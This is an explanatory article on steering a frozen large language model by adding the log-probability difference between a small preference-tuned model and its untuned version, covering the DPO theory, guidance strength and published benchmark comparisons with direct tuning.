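# Steering a frozen large language model with a small preference-tuned model: guidance strength, preference gains and diversity

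## Language models, preference tuning and steering with a small pair

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. After its first training on web text, it is fluent but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on human judgements about which of two answers is better. This further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers can get much of the same effect without changing the large model's weights. They tune a much smaller model, compare its predictions with those it made before tuning, and add the difference to the large model's predictions as it writes. A single number sets how much the difference counts.

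### From scores to text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the network computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

p(w) = exp(u_w) / Σ_v exp(u_v)

Here u_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

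Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary, where the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the logits for the next word are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Always choosing the most likely word produces generic, repetitive text. Plain sampling can produce odd text, because a real vocabulary has many unlikely tokens whose small probabilities add up. The usual compromise is to divide every logit by a temperature τ before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and favours the most likely words, while a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution.

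| Next word | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy | | 0.19 | 0.93 | 1.21 | 1.38 |

The last row measures how spread out each distribution is. Entropy is the average of minus the log-probability of whatever comes up:

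H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For four equally likely words, it is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. When entropy over whole responses is low, a user who asks the same thing ten times will get much the same answer each time.

A second quantity compares two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

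KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of how much higher their log-probability is under P than under Q. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the four-word case, moving from τ = 1 to τ = 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.08 with the sharper distribution as P, and 0.11 with the two swapped. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the usual sense, and the gap between the two directions can be much larger than in this example. If a model puts all its probability on "all", its divergence from the original distribution is log(1/0.44), or about 0.8, which is modest for a model that has lost all its variety. With the two swapped, the divergence is infinite, because the collapsed model gives zero probability to three words that the original often produced. Preference tuning uses the first direction,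 which penalizes this collapse less.

### How training brings a model into line with preferences

Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives high probability to each next token in an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer repeats this procedure on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the difference with a question about the capital of France. A pretrained model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because web text contains lists of such questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

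The third stage is preference tuning. It works on whole responses and, unlike imitation, it also uses examples of what to avoid. People (or, often now, another model) see two responses to one prompt and pick the better. The classic recipe then trains a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score r. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

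P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r_1 − r_2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Response 1 should win about 73% of comparisons if its reward is 1 higher than response 2's, and about 88% if it is 2 higher. As with logits, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The datasets can be fairly small. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose training method became the template, used on the order of 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

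The trouble is that a reward model only approximates what people want. Pushed hard enough, training will find responses that score well and read badly, which is over-optimisation. The standard guard is to charge for movement away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to increase reward. β is fixed before training starts, so changing it requires another training run.

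Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023), has the same goal but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For each response, the log-ratio s is its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the starting model. DPO minimises −log σ(β(s_chosen − s_rejected)) over the recorded pairs, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Here βs takes the place of the reward described above.

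In that expression, a smaller β means the tuned model must move further from its starting point to fit the same preference. To fit a 73% preference, for example, β times the gap in log-ratios must equal 1, so the gap must be 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.1.

DPO made preference tuning cheap enough for small groups to try. Lambert notes that DPO came out slightly behind reinforcement learning in final quality in several comparisons, but that developers keep using it because it is much simpler to run. That simplicity suits a method that trains only a small model.

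### Borrowing the effect of tuning from a small pair

Steering uses three models. The large model, p_L, generates the text, and its weights never change. The other two are the small pair. The expert, p_E, is a small model after preference tuning, and the reference, p_A, is the same model before tuning. At every step, all three receive the same text so far. For each token in the vocabulary, the software subtracts the reference's log-probability from the expert's, multiplies the difference by a guidance coefficient α and adds the result to the large model's score. It then samples the next token from the softmax of the totals. The expert and the reference mostly share the small model's gaps in knowledge and clumsy writing, so the subtraction mostly cancels these and leaves roughly the change that tuning made.

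In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) steered Meta's pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its pretrained version as the small pair. They applied the difference between the two at full strength (α = 1). Averaged over five evaluations, the steered model closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and Meta's tuned 70B chat model.

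The results behind that average varied widely. On AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, steering raised the win rate from 3.7% to 88.0%, close to the directly tuned model's 90.4%. On grade-school arithmetic problems, it raised accuracy from 9.6% to 32.0%, only about half of the gain from direct tuning, which reached 51.8%. A small pair may be better at transferring style and format than skill at a task, which would explain the difference. The pattern also fits Lambert's description of preference tuning as largely a matter of style. However, Meta's chat models were trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the difference between the two 7B models combined the effects of both stages. Much of the rise in win rate may come from a pretrained model starting to answer questions at all.

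The basic result has held up on newer models. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), a tuned and an untuned OLMo 2 model, each with 1 billion parameters, steered the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The steered model consistently outperformed both the unsteered 8B model and the tuned 1B model on its own. In *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (September 2026), Xie, Zhang and Gong applied the idea to image and video generators, where a small pair improved larger models that had never been tuned for the target reward.

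### Why not just tune the large model?

The first reason papers give for steering a large model with a small one is the compute needed to tune the large model directly. Lambert cites figures for Olmo 3 Think, an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the supervised stage, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which comes to nearly 37,000 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning took about five days, and the team later continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, adding roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. Developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final runs.

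The preference stage, though, needed comparatively little compute. A full sweep of learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours of running time with 64 GPUs per job, although unstable hardware spread it over several days. The long reinforcement learning run rewarded answers that a program could check rather than answers that people preferred. An organisation that already owns a 32B model and the machines to train it therefore has little reason to avoid one round of preference tuning because of the computing cost.

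A better reason to use a small pair is that tuning the large model directly has to be repeated. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* that both reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO require retraining whenever preferences or tasks change. Xie and colleagues add that each new checkpoint of the large model also needs its own run, so the tuning doesn't carry over from one checkpoint to the next. With a small pair, one inexpensive run produces the difference between the tuned and untuned models, and every compatible large model can then use it, including later releases in the same family.

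Steering requires the large model's scores for the next token but not its weights, which many companies keep private. Liu and colleagues had access to only the five highest log-probabilities at each step from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but steering still improved its accuracy on questions about recent events.

Steering also lets an operator adjust the strength of the preference guidance. The coefficient α is a number in the sampling software, so the operator can change it for each request, perhaps setting it low for brainstorming and high where a reliable tone matters more than variety. A tuned model has one setting of β built in, so the strength is the same for every user.

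However, steering adds computation for every token, because two extra models must run alongside the large one, though the addition is small when the pair is small. Xie and colleagues concede that a service with heavy traffic and one fixed objective could do better by training the steered behaviour back into the large model. The case for a small pair is strongest when there are many objectives and models change often, or when different users want different steering strengths.

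All of these advantages depend on choosing α well. At α = 0 the small pair has no effect on the large model, and at α = 1 the large model receives the change from tuning at the size it had in the small model. Larger values, such as 2 or 10, are possible and might improve responses further, but the small pair's difference is an imperfect guide to what people want, learned by a weaker model. As α grows, this difference increasingly outweighs the knowledge and range that made the large model worth using. The practical question is how much each increase in α improves preference quality, and how much it reduces variety and eventually quality itself.

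## What the difference between the two small models measures

If tuning worked perfectly, the log-ratio between the expert and the reference would equal the reward that tuning maximised, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. Real tuning is imperfect, so the log-ratio also reflects everything else that changed in the small model during tuning.

### From a training goal to a reward

For a single prompt, the goal of preference tuning is to find the distribution p over responses y that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty:

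Σ_y p(y) r(y) − β Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / p_A(y) )

To solve this, take the reference, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

p\*(y) = p_A(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y p_A(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two distributions:

r(y) = β log( p\*(y) / p_A(y) ) + β log Z

Substituting this for r reduces the goal to β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when p equals p\*, so p\* is the best possible tuned model. If the expert equals p\*, the reward of any response is β times its log-ratio s, plus β log Z.

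The constant β log Z is the same for every response to a prompt but differs between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by such a constant, because they predict the same preferences and lead to the same tuned model. It proves that every reward has an equivalent of the form β times a log-ratio, so using this form doesn't limit which preferences can be represented. Because the log-ratio leaves out the constant, it can be used to rank two answers to the same question but not to tell which of two questions got the better answer.

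As a toy example, suppose a user asks for help and the small model has only three possible replies.

| Reply | Reward | Reference | Expert (β = 1) | Log-ratio (β = 1) | Expert (β = 0.5) | Log-ratio (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.77 | 0.07 | −2.11 |
| Yes, later | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Yes, now | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.23 | 0.66 | 1.89 |

At β = 1 the log-ratios are 1 apart, like the rewards. At β = 0.5 they are 2 apart, and the middle reply's log-ratio has changed sign although its reward is the same. A negative log-ratio therefore doesn't mean the response is bad. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that the average log-ratio over the reference's own responses is −KL(p_A ‖ p_E), which is negative whenever tuning has changed the model's output distribution. This helps explain why the probability of the preferred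 responses often falls during DPO training. It has to fall on average if the developer first fine-tuned the reference on those same responses.

### Why the tuning method doesn't matter

The derivation also works in reverse. For any tuned model and the reference model it started from, we can define a reward r as β times their log-ratio. Multiplying the reference by exp(r/β) then gives the tuned model, which is therefore the optimum for that reward. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to justify steering with pairs of models that were not trained on preference comparisons. One of the tuned models it uses is Vicuna, a Llama model trained to imitate ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

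The argument is correct, but it shows only that every tuned model maximises some reward, which would be equally true of a model ruined by a bug in the training code. Whether a particular model's reward resembles what people want has to be tested.

Mitchell and colleagues call the log-ratio a "behavior delta" and illustrate it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small expert gives high probability to places but can't identify the right one. The small reference also gives high probability to his year of birth. The log-ratio therefore favours places over years, and the large model supplies the right city. Their measurements, on Llama and Falcon models from 2023 with GPT-4 as the judge, roughly fit this picture. A larger pretrained model mostly improved factual accuracy, while a larger tuned model mostly improved helpfulness. Steering a large pretrained model with a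 small pair produced nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from replacing a small tuned model with a large one.

### A score for every token

People judge a response when it is complete, but steering needs a score for each possible next token. The log-ratio supplies one because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

s(y) = Σ_t [ log p_E(y_t | text so far) − log p_A(y_t | text so far) ]

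Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Search* that this turns one reward at the end into a reward at every step, with no further training. In the toy example at β = 1, the 1.23 for "Yes, now" splits into 0.59 for "Yes" and 0.64 for "now", while the 0.23 for "Yes, later" splits into 0.59 for "Yes" and −0.36 for "later".

The negative score for "later" looks strange, since the full reply is better than "No". It makes sense once the score includes what each token does to the response's prospects. Rafailov and colleagues derive the general relation for an optimal expert:

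β s_t = r_t + V(text after token t) − V(text before token t)

Here r_t is any reward given at that token, and V is the value of an unfinished text. When the only reward comes at the end, V is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference might finish the text. This average gives more weight to endings with high rewards, because a tuned model would favour them. In the example, V is 0.77 before the reply begins and 1.36 after "Yes". Adding "later" gives a reward of 1 when 2 was still possible, so the score drops by 0.36.

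When the log-ratios are summed over a run of tokens, the intermediate values cancel, so the sum for an unfinished response, times β, equals its current value minus the value of the bare prompt. Zhou and colleagues use this sum to judge how well an unfinished response is likely to turn out. At any single step, the value before the next token is the same for every candidate, so the log-ratio ranks candidates by immediate reward plus future prospects. Some other steering methods train a separate network, called a critic, to make that estimate. Rafailov and colleagues show that, in theory, a pair of small models provides the same estimate.

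All of this assumes that the expert is optimal after every possible beginning of a response, as well as for whole responses. A real expert learned from a limited number of comparisons between complete responses, and many ways of dividing the credit among tokens would fit those comparisons equally well. Rafailov and colleagues offer some encouraging evidence from a 2.8-billion-parameter model they tuned to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and turned the entry-level position into a management one. The token scores fell at the two errors and barely moved elsewhere. But this example was picked by hand, so it doesn't show how accurate the token scores are in general.

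Their results with beam search are less encouraging. Beam search keeps several of the most probable unfinished responses at each step instead of one. If the expert is optimal, this amounts to searching for high reward while staying close to the reference. With five beams, summaries won 10–15% more often against human-preferred ones. With more than five, there was an early sign of over-optimisation, as summaries became extremely long and won less often, even though GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour length.

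Steering a larger model adds another problem, because V is calculated as if the small model will finish the text. In the example, the reference follows "Yes" with "now" a quarter of the time. Suppose a large model opens with "Yes" as often as the reference does, but follows it with "now" nine times out of ten. The correct score for "Yes" would then be 0.72, but the small pair would still give 0.59.

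### How well the log-ratio ranks unfamiliar responses

The log-ratio reflects every change that tuning made, intended or not. If annotators tended to pick the longer answer, the expert learned to write longer answers, and the log-ratio gives them higher scores. Lambert lists length bias among the known hazards of preference tuning. Similarly, if the expert was tuned to imitate a teacher, the log-ratio favors the teacher's mannerisms.

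Researchers can test the log-ratio by measuring how often it ranks the preferred response in a pair above the rejected one. They usually compare it with an explicit reward model, which has the same underlying network but computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit reward models and DPO models on the same comparisons, using three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the training dataset, the two kinds were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the DPO log-ratio's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The DPO log-ratio was also less accurate when the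 prompts stayed the same but a different model, Llama 3 8B, wrote the responses, which is close to what happens in steering.

The gap also affected later training. When Lin and colleagues used each reward to label data for two more rounds of DPO, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the log-ratio.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and separated two kinds of unfamiliarity. Guessing would score 50%.

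| Training data | Test data | Explicit model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
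| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The log-ratio performs poorly on new wording but not especially poorly on new subjects. After training on chat, it was even the more accurate of the two on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues tested only chat, question answering and summaries, which may be why they did not find this advantage. The two papers also differ on new pairs from the training dataset, where Lin and colleagues found a tie, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points in chat.

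Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to how the two rewards learn. Paraphrases have similar internal representations, so an explicit reward model that learns to score one highly will usually score the other highly too. The log-ratio can rise only if the probabilities of particular tokens rise, which lowers the probabilities of other tokens that could have filled the same position, including synonyms.

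In their cleanest test, they trained models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, while the log-ratio was right about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the log-ratio towards the wrong ranking. Eight fixed sentences are an extreme training set, and the drop in the chat experiment was much smaller.

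In the same paper, Razin and colleagues prove that a log-ratio can be reliable even on tasks where the expert can't write good answers itself. They confirm this with a puzzle that requires finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The tuned model never produced a valid route, but its log-ratio distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%. A small expert can therefore be useful to a large model that writes better answers than the expert could.

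It is uncertain how far these percentages apply to steering, because both papers scored complete responses, while steering compares possible next tokens after the same text. Still, a larger model will often phrase things differently from the small pair's training data, and the log-ratio fell furthest behind an explicit model on new wording.

### Training the small model as a reward from the start

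The log-ratio of a DPO pair is a by-product of training a chatbot. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a small model purely to guide others. It has the architecture of an ordinary language model, p_R, and its log-probability is the reward:

r(y) = Σ_t log p_R(y_t | text so far)

The training loss is −log σ(β_r (log p_R(chosen) − log p_R(rejected))), which is the DPO loss without the reference. During generation, the software multiplies log p_R by a coefficient and adds the result to the large model's scores. As with DPO, writing the reward as a log-probability excludes no reward, because subtracting log Σ_y exp(r(y)) from any reward r gives the log of a probability distribution, and the subtracted amount is the same for every response to the prompt.

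GenARM needs one extra model at each step instead of two, but it has no reference model to subtract. In a pair, the expert and the reference are identical before tuning, so their log-ratio is zero and steering has no effect. A GenARM model starts as a complete language model, so adding its scores before any training would push the large model towards text to which the small one assigns high probability. Training only has to separate chosen responses from rejected ones, so some of this effect probably remains.

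Xu and colleagues say GenARM has a different advantage, which is that its reward can guide any base model, whereas DPO ties the result to one. This limit applies to a DPO model used alone but not to a DPO pair, because the reference model inside the log-ratio doesn't have to be the model that generates the text.

Their main test used Tulu 2, a family of open models from 2023. A 7B reward model guided the 7B, 13B and 70B versions, which had only had supervised fine-tuning. In win rate against the unguided 7B version, guidance beat direct DPO tuning at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B, it closed more than 70% of the gap between the unguided model and the DPO version. When win rate was measured against GPT-4 instead, guidance closed about half of the gap at 70B, or just over 60% after a correction for response length.

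These are good results for a 7B model guiding a model ten times its size. They don't show that GenARM is better than a DPO pair, because none of the baselines in that test used a DPO pair for steering.

### The scale of the log-ratio

As the toy example showed, the β used in training should set the scale of what the pair adds to the large model. If two pairs learned the same reward, one trained at β = 0.1 should shift the large model as much at α = 1 as one trained at β = 0.5 does at α = 5. For that reason alone, an α value from one paper means little for another pair. Pairs tuned by imitation have no β, and their scale depends on how long and how hard they were trained.

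In practice, lowering β can leave the model closer to the reference, contrary to the usual reasoning, because training stops before it reaches the optimum. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, tuned a 4B Qwen3 model at several values of β, keeping everything else the same. The KL divergence from the reference was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01, rose to 0.83 at β = 0.002, and was close to zero for still smaller values.

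The cause is that β also controls how strongly each comparison pushes on the weights. Let Δ be the gap in log-ratio between the chosen and the rejected response. The push is β σ(−βΔ), which is only β/2 at the start of training, when Δ is zero. Suppose training effectively stalls once the push falls below some small threshold τ. The gap it reaches is then

Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1), for β > 2τ

When β is below 2τ, training makes no progress. The gap peaks when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks after that. Kruzhilov estimates τ at roughly 0.0006 in these runs, which puts the peak near β = 0.003.

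Most preference tuning uses larger values of β. Lin and colleagues used 0.03, and the Tulu 2 reward model used 0.1. In that range, a larger β shrinks the log-ratios, but less than proportionally. With Kruzhilov's threshold, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 shrinks the predicted gap by a factor of about 5, not 10. The formula only roughly models where training stops, and Kruzhilov's main runs used plain gradient descent. AdamW, a more common optimiser that adapts its step sizes, partly hides the effect, although training with it still stalled at very small β.

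The scale can't be recovered from the training loss either, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov trained one model at β = 0.01 and another at β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. Their loss curves nearly coincided, but one model's KL divergence from the reference was about three times the other's, and their win rates on a standard benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. On a second dataset, the KL divergences differed tenfold.

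GenARM may be an example of the same problem. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness at β_r = 0.5 and another for harmlessness at β_r = 0.01. In theory, the harmlessness model should have had far larger scores and needed a far smaller coefficient. Yet they varied its coefficient between 0 and 5, and the helpfulness coefficient only between 0 and 1. Harmlessness may have needed stronger guidance, or its scores may never have grown as large as the theory predicts. β alone isn't enough to tell which. Anyone adopting a new pair has to measure its log-ratios on sample text to interpret a given α.

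## How the difference is added to the large model's scores

Steering combines the log-ratio with the large model's own predictions one token at a time. The usual rule is a weighted sum of logits:

p_α = softmax[ z_L + α (z_E − z_A) ]

Here z_L, z_E and z_A are the logits of the large model, the expert and the reference, with one number for each token in the vocabulary. A model's log-probabilities are its logits minus a constant, and the softmax ignores constants, so subtracting logits works as well as subtracting log-probabilities. Written with probabilities, the sum becomes a product:

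p_α(w) ∝ p_L(w) × ( p_E(w) / p_A(w) )^α

If tuning doubled a token's probability in the small model, steering doubles its weight in the large model at α = 1 and quadruples it at α = 2.

### One step of generation

Suppose a user has asked for the capital of Australia, and only three words could come next. Running each model once over the text so far gives the probabilities in the first three columns below. The fourth column shows the difference, and the last two show the rule's results at two guidance strengths.

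| Next word | Large model | Reference | Expert | Log-ratio | Guided, α = 0.5 | Guided, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Sydney | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The two untuned models would most likely start another question, as pretrained models often do. Tuning taught the small model to answer instead, so "What" has a strongly negative log-ratio. Tuning made both cities more likely by the same factor, so the tuned small model on its own would still usually answer "Sydney". In the guided distribution, "What" has almost no probability, and Canberra is still three times as likely as Sydney, as it is in the large model.

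All three models then receive the text with the sampled token added. After the first token, the small models therefore score text that neither would necessarily have generated.

The large model and the two small models can be given different prompts. When Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 in 2024, they put the question to the chat expert in the chat format used in its tuning, but gave the large model and the reference the plain question. On one benchmark, the expert's prompt also included a paragraph of instructions to be helpful, honest and safe. The difference between the two small models' scores then reflects the prompts as well as the tuning.

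### From removing toxic text to imitating tuning

Liu, Sap and colleagues introduced the rule in *DExperts* (2021) to stop OpenAI's GPT-2 from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned both small models, one on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the other on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. Both models picked up the general style of online comments, so subtracting one model's scores from the other's cancelled that style and left mostly the difference in toxicity.

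In a test on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 short continuations of each, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts. Steering it at α = 2 with a pair of models built on GPT-2 Small cut this to 12%. A pair as big as the steered model did no better, at 13%, although its text was more fluent. This was early evidence that the pair could be much smaller than the model it steers. Steering matched the best earlier method even when each small model was trained on only about 650 comments, which took about three minutes on one GPU.

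The choice of what to subtract mattered a lot. When the team replaced the non-toxic expert with the large model itself, the toxic share rose to 19%. Perplexity rose to 52, compared with 38 for the full small pair and 25 without steering. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model, and it is lower for fluent text. With no second comment-trained model to cancel the style of online comments, the subtraction steered the large model away from that style as well as from toxicity.

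Mitchell and colleagues derived the same sum in 2023 from the theory of rewards. They replaced the expert's starting model with a larger one to estimate the result of tuning the larger one, and called this emulated fine-tuning. The derivation requires the subtracted model to be the expert's starting model and fixes the coefficient at 1. They used adjustable weights only to mix two different rewards.

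Proxy-tuning, as Liu and colleagues named the method in 2024, uses the same three models. Their main contribution was comparing it with direct tuning on standard benchmarks, and they varied α in only one side experiment.

### Two ways to read the sum

At α = 1, the terms can be grouped in two ways:

z_L + (z_E − z_A) = z_E + (z_L − z_A)

The left side adds the small model's tuning to the large model, while the right side adds to the small expert whatever the large model learned from pretraining that the small one didn't. In the example, the large model gives Canberra 1.9 times the probability that the reference does, and Sydney 0.4 times. Multiplying the expert's probabilities by these ratios produces the same guided distribution as before, with Canberra at 0.71.

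Both groupings give the same result, but each has a different natural baseline, and steering is worthwhile only if it beats both. For the left side, the baseline is the untuned large model, which steering nearly always beats. For the right side, it is the expert alone, which takes much less compute than running all three models.

The sum can be read as an expert with extra knowledge only when α = 1. At α = 0.5, for example, it includes only half of the expert's score.

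### How much of direct tuning carries over

On average, the steered 70B Llama 2 model closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and Meta's tuned one. The table below adds the 7B expert alone as a second baseline. The last two columns are calculated from the scores that Liu and colleagues published. Closing 100% of the gap would mean that steering did as well as direct tuning.

| Test | Tuned 7B | Untuned 70B | Steered 70B | Tuned 70B | Gap closed from untuned 70B | Gap closed from tuned 7B |
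|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| GSM arithmetic (accuracy) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (accuracy) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, open answers (true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | no gap |
| ToxiGen (toxic responses, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | no gap |

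The shares in the first of these columns average 87%, close to the published figure. Those in the other column are much lower. On open-ended instructions, steering captured 70% of what a user would gain by moving from the tuned 7B model to the tuned 70B one, but only about 30% on arithmetic and multiple choice. Much of the published figure reflects things the 7B chat model could already do alone.

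The result above 100% comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The steered 70B model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, and the directly tuned one 85.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights may damage its knowledge, while steering leaves that knowledge intact. That could be right, but Meta's 7B chat model also outscored its 70B chat model on this test, and the 7B model presumably had less knowledge to protect. The 7B model's tuning may simply have made its answers more cautious, and steering may have passed that caution on to the 70B model.

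Mitchell and colleagues used the small tuned model as their starting point, so their figure of nearly 70% for factual accuracy is the stricter kind. It is an average over three model families, tested on 256 everyday chatbot requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Steering improved helpfulness less, which fits the right-hand reading of the sum, in which the large model supplies knowledge while the tuning stays at the small model's quality.

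GPT-4's fact-checking in that experiment was noisy. It agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Experts tuned for a single task show a similar split between knowledge and skill. Liu and colleagues trained one 7B expert on trivia questions and another on arithmetic problems, then used each to steer the untuned 70B model:

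| Task | Tuned 7B | Steered 70B | Tuned 70B | Gap closed from tuned 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 95% |
| Arithmetic | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 49% |

For trivia, steering mostly needs to change how the large model presents a fact it has already learned. Multi-step calculations seem to need more than that. The arithmetic expert did transfer its format, though. Over 99.7% of the steered model's answers put the final number after four hash signs, a convention that only the expert had learned from the training data.

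With the 13B model and the chat pair, steering changed the most likely next token at only 17.3% of positions on AlpacaFarm and 13.5% on arithmetic, most often near the start of a response. Within equations, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.13 to the left of the equals sign and 0.06 to the right, so the pair influenced how the model set up a calculation more than the result it stated.

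### Newer comparisons with direct tuning

The pretrained Llama 2 models had a lot of room to improve. In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) steered stronger models, the instruction-tuned 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images as well as text, at α = 0.5. Their 7B experts were trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the experiment tests whether reasoning habits transfer, not whether human preferences do.

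One of these experts, VL-Rethinker, also exists in a directly trained 72B version, which allows a fair comparison:

| Benchmark | 72B model | Steered by 7B pair | Directly trained 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 74.8 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| MathVerse | 55.1 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| MathVision | 38.1 | 39.5 | 43.9 |
| MMMU | 68.0 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| R1-Onevision-Bench | 52.0 | 54.4 | 57.9 |

Steering produced between a quarter and just over 60% of the gain from direct training. Even direct training gained less than a point on MMMU, which depends heavily on specialist knowledge. Results with the other experts were less consistent. One of them, OpenVLThinker, raised the 32B model's MathVision score by 2.4 points but lowered the 72B model's by 1.9.

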